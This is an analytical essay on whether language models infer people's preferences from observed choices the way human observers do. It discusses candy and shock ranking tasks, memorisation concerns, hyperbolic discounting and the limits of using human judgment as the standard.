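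A cue can fit a person's ranking even if that person didn't use it, and people do talk about the chooser's state of mind when asked to explain a choice. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed 71 people a map of someone's walk to a place to eat and asked them to explain the route in writing. Most explanations mentioned a preference, a mistaken belief or a temptation. One participant wrote that "the temptation was too much to fight". But a walk past a donut shop prompts such explanations more than a stack of 47 cards does, so people may not reason the same way when they sort cards.

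### What the scores compare

GPT-4o agreed with the mean human ranking more closely than the average person did (0.97 versus 0.90 for candies, and 0.87 versus 0.76 for shocks), but it was asked every question repeatedly, which let its random errors cancel out. However, each person's own ranking is part of that mean, which raises the human scores slightly.

A fairer comparison is between GPT-4o and the average of several people. Judging by how much the participants' rankings varied, the average of about four new people would score 0.97 on candies, and the average of two or three would score 0.87 on shocks. So the average of dozens of GPT-4o runs agrees with the group about as well as the average of two to four people would. More runs would hardly help, since averaging can't remove errors that GPT-4o makes every time.

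Using averages is defensible. Psychologists test their own theories against group means, as Jern and colleagues did with the inverse decision-making model, and averaging is a sensible way to find out what a language model tends to conclude. But a mean may describe hardly anyone. If a model put the choice to accept four shocks rather than one in the middle of its ranking on every run, it would match the participants' mean but few of the participants themselves.

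Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared people with five models on a task in which they chose their own goals. People varied a good deal, but runs of the same model varied little. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, argue that claims of human-likeness should cover such variation as well as the average. For the shock choices, researchers could score each run separately and group similar runs, as Jern and colleagues grouped similar people. If some runs followed the absolute criterion and others the relative one, that would be a more striking resemblance to people than a score of 0.87.

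### How far three simple questions get

Imagine someone who sorts the candy cards into four piles by asking these questions in order:

- Was X in every bag? If so, the card goes in the lowest pile.
- Did the person take X by itself? If so, it goes in the highest pile.
- Did the person take more candies than any other bag held? If so, it goes in the second-lowest pile.

All the remaining cards go in the second-highest pile. This person never thinks about what the chooser might like. Yet if cards in the same pile count as tied, the resulting ranking correlates at 0.95 with people's mean ranking, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's when it writes out its reasoning. The first two questions alone give a correlation of 0.92, the same as Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B.

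It is easy to find good questions when you already know how people ranked the cards, so this isn't a fair test of the feature-based account. But it shows that a correlation of 0.95 is compatible with very shallow processing. (The same piles would do badly on shocks, where they put taking one shock instead of four in the highest pile.)

Shah and colleagues warn that a model can fit human data well overall and still fail on the contrasts that matter most. Here, those are pairs of choices where a simple cue and the Bayesian model give opposite answers. The 47 choices already contain some:

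| Items | Cue | Stronger evidence according to the cue | Stronger evidence according to the Bayesian model | People's mean ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candies | Fewer candies taken | 34: {X} over {A} | 37: {X, A} over {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D} | 30.5 and 37.0 |
| Candies | More candies given up | 23: {X, A} over {B}, {C} and {D} | 34: {X} over {A} | 23.0 and 30.5 |
| Shocks | More shocks accepted | 27: {X, A, B, C} over {A, B, C, D} | 40: {X} over {A}, {B} and {C} | 26.3 and 42.0 |
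| Shocks | More shocks turned down | 44: {X} over {A, B} and {C, D} | 21: {X, A, B} over {B, C, D} | 26.8 and 19.6 |

In choice 37, the person gets A whichever bag they take, so they are effectively choosing X over B, C and D. Choice 37 is therefore better evidence that the person likes X than choice 34 is, even though the person took two candies in choice 37. The absolute and relative criteria agree on every pair in the table, and people agree with them on the first three pairs.

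On the last pair, people follow the cue and rank choice 44 above choice 21. Almost anyone would take one shock over two, so choice 44 reveals little about the person's preferences. Choice 21 reveals more, because the person gets B either way and accepts X and A instead of C and D. A language model that also ranked choice 44 higher would agree with people by making the same mistake.

Every model judged all of these pairs in the original comparison, so Liu and colleagues could find out by looking up the models' answers, without running a new experiment.

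Choices 42 and 47 are a harder test because counting items can't distinguish them. In both, the person takes X and gives up A, B, C and D, which are in four separate bags in choice 42 and in one bag in choice 47. According to the Bayesian model, choice 47 is stronger evidence when the items are candies, and choice 42 is stronger when they are shocks. People's order reversed in the same way, with mean ranks of 42.3 (choice 42) and 44.4 (choice 47) for candies, and 43.1 and 23.5 for shocks. A cue based on the size of the largest rejected bag could produce this reversal, but only if the observer knew to flip it for shocks, which already requires some idea of what people want and avoid.

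### Same answers from different workings

A language model that passed all these tests might still not work the way people do. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) makes the general point with two clocks that keep the same time. Knowing that one is digital inside doesn't tell you that the other is. The paper also gives an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao, in which one student passes an exam by understanding the material and another passes by cheating.

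Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of crediting a machine with the process that explains people's answers because it gives the same answers. Their example is Centaur, a language model trained on people's decisions in 160 psychology experiments. On a standard task about learning from rewards, other language models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur when given only information about the task's structure. A good fit therefore didn't depend on what Centaur had learned from the human decisions.

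Functionalists in the philosophy of mind could reply that a mental state is defined by what it does, so anything in GPT-4o that plays the role of a belief about what Alice likes is such a belief, whatever it is made of. But that role includes more than producing the right ranking. In Hilary Putnam's original version of functionalism, as Da Pelo and colleagues describe it, a state's relations to other mental states count as well as its relations to inputs and outputs. Someone who believes that Alice loves eggplant will also expect her to order it again, recommend a restaurant that serves it and be surprised if she leaves it on her plate. A functionalist should check whether GPT-4o's conclusion about a chooser has similar effects.

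*From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models reliably give reasonable explanations of observed choices, and that a method built on this finding improved preference learning in experiments with about 900 people. But the small Gemma model in the flight experiments was better at rating a user's preferences than at acting on them. The candy task measures only the ranking, so it can't show whether GPT-4o has the same problem.

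### Could the models have remembered the answers?

Jern and colleagues put their data and materials online, and their paper lists people's mean rank for every choice. Liu and colleagues accept that the models may have trained on this material. They argue that the switch to pairs, the shuffling and the reworded prompts kept any such training from helping the models.

No published table contains the answer to a question about black and brown candies in two particular arrangements, which is a strong argument against simple copying. The models' poor answers without written reasoning are further evidence, since a model that had memorised the answers could presumably have given them straight away.

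Replacing the original study's letters with colours doesn't rule out memory altogether. A model that can reason before answering could translate the colours back into letters and recall roughly where each choice ranked. More plausibly, it could have learned the paper's general principles. Memory might also help explain why the models' shock rankings were closer to people's than to the Bayesian criteria, since the published human ranks include people's mistakes.

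The best way to test whether a model relies on memory would be to use new choices. The rules behind the 47 existing choices exclude many others, such as X over {A, B} and {A, C}, and a sixth candy would make more possible. Researchers could collect human rankings of these new choices and keep them private until they had tested the models. If a model agreed with people much less on the new choices than on equally difficult old ones, it probably relied on memory for the old ones.

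### What it means to assume that people are rational

Liu and colleagues conclude that language models assume people are more rational than they are, both when predicting choices and when inferring preferences. But "rational" means taking the gamble with the higher expected value in the first task, and tending to take the candy you value more in the second. Someone who takes a certain $5 over an even chance of $12 isn't rational in the first sense, but may be in the second if they dislike risk. A model could therefore expect people to follow their own tastes closely without expecting them to maximise expected value, so evidence that it makes one assumption doesn't show that it makes the other.

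The candy rankings also can't show how often a model assumes people's choices depart from their tastes, because assuming that people never err gives nearly the same order as assuming that they sometimes do. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.95 with the absolute criterion is compatible with either assumption.

The repeated-choice questions in Jern and colleagues' third experiment could tell them apart, for instance by comparing someone who chooses X over A three times with someone who does so once. No published study appears to have asked a language model these questions.

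The prompt would need to allow the answer that both people's choices are equally strong evidence, because that is the correct answer if choosers never err. It would also need a control for counting, since three choices might seem like stronger evidence than one just because there are more of them. For instance, one person could be offered a single bag containing X on three occasions, and another person on only one, with no alternative each time. If a model rates the first person as liking X more, it is responding to the number of choices.

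Researchers could test how much error a model assumes in people's choices by describing someone who chose X over A nine times and A over X once, then asking how likely that person is to choose X next. An observer who expected perfect consistency couldn't explain this record unless the person liked X and A equally. Varying the record would show how readily the model treats an inconsistent choice as a mistake.

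### When observers agree and are wrong

A model that matches human observers can still be wrong about what the chooser prefers. If people make systematic mistakes when they choose, observers who overlook those mistakes can all draw the same wrong conclusion.

Evans and colleagues describe a diner who eats at a donut shop on two days. On a third day, the diner takes a longer route that avoids a donut shop and eats at a vegetarian cafe. The number of visits suggests that the diner prefers donuts, but the detour suggests that they prefer the cafe and know they would give in to temptation if they passed a donut shop.

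Their model explains this with hyperbolic discounting, in which even a short delay sharply reduces a reward's value. A reward *d* steps away is worth its full utility divided by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets how impatient the person is. In a version with invented numbers and *k* = 1, donuts are worth 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, when the regret sets in, for a total of 2. The cafe is worth 2 on arrival and 6 one step later, for a total of 8. The donut shop is three steps from home. The cafe is five steps away if the diner walks past the donut shop and six by the detour.

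| Where the diner is | Donuts | Cafe, past the shop | Cafe, by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 0.90 | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| At the donut shop | 6.00 | 2.17 | – |

At home, the diner thinks the short walk to the cafe is best. But at the shop door, the donuts are worth 10 − 8/2 = 6, much more than the cafe, so the diner goes in. A diner who foresees this takes the detour if there is one and otherwise settles for donuts. That person may eat donuts most days despite valuing the cafe four times as much.

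Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the cafe. A version without this kind of impatience inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the cafe visit as a random mistake.

When 50 people judged the same three days, 54% said that the diner preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but it is 27 people against 23, which is too close to an even split to tell apart in a sample of this size. (They give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, though for 50 people it should be about 14.) The result does show that many observers look beyond the number of visits. It also shows the weakness of using observers as the standard, because about half of them must be wrong whichever place the diner prefers.

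Evans and colleagues themselves call for standards other than human judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't provide such a standard. They model a person as a set of preferences and a planner that turns those preferences into actions. Any behaviour fits any preferences if the planner is strange enough. If Alice orders eggplant for lunch, she may love it and choose well, or hate it and reliably choose what she likes least. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the preferences and the planner adds hardly any complexity.

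To infer people's preferences from their choices, an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes, and these assumptions don't come from watching the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. A language model that interprets choices as people do may have learned the same assumptions, which it couldn't have learned from records of behaviour alone. But agreement that comes from shared assumptions can't show that those assumptions are true of a particular chooser.

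### Expectations and behaviour

People do not always choose as others expect them to, so Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of alignment and suggest training a separate model for each. One model would match human expectations and avoid habits such as cutting corners to save effort. The other would match human behaviour, including mistakes, and stand in for people in simulations. Tak and colleagues see a similar tension, since human-like emotional biases may be desirable in a model that simulates people.

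The division makes sense for a model's own conduct. A travel assistant shouldn't get tired and book the first flight it finds, though a simulated traveller perhaps should. The division works less well for preference inference, because an assistant has to interpret the choices of real people. If it expects them to choose better than they do, it will mistake their errors for preferences. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could correctly predict every time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

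People don't always expect others to choose rationally. Those who explained the walk past the donut shop expected temptation and mistaken beliefs, so a model would have to allow for both to match their expectations.

Neither expectations nor behaviour fully captures a third target, what the chooser actually values. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) concerns models trained on people's stated preferences between answers, and assumes that bias can hide a person's true preferences. Liu and colleagues could reply that they propose two targets for training and don't claim that either is what a person actually values. But an assistant would then need both kinds of knowledge in one model to predict a user's mistakes without treating them as preferences.
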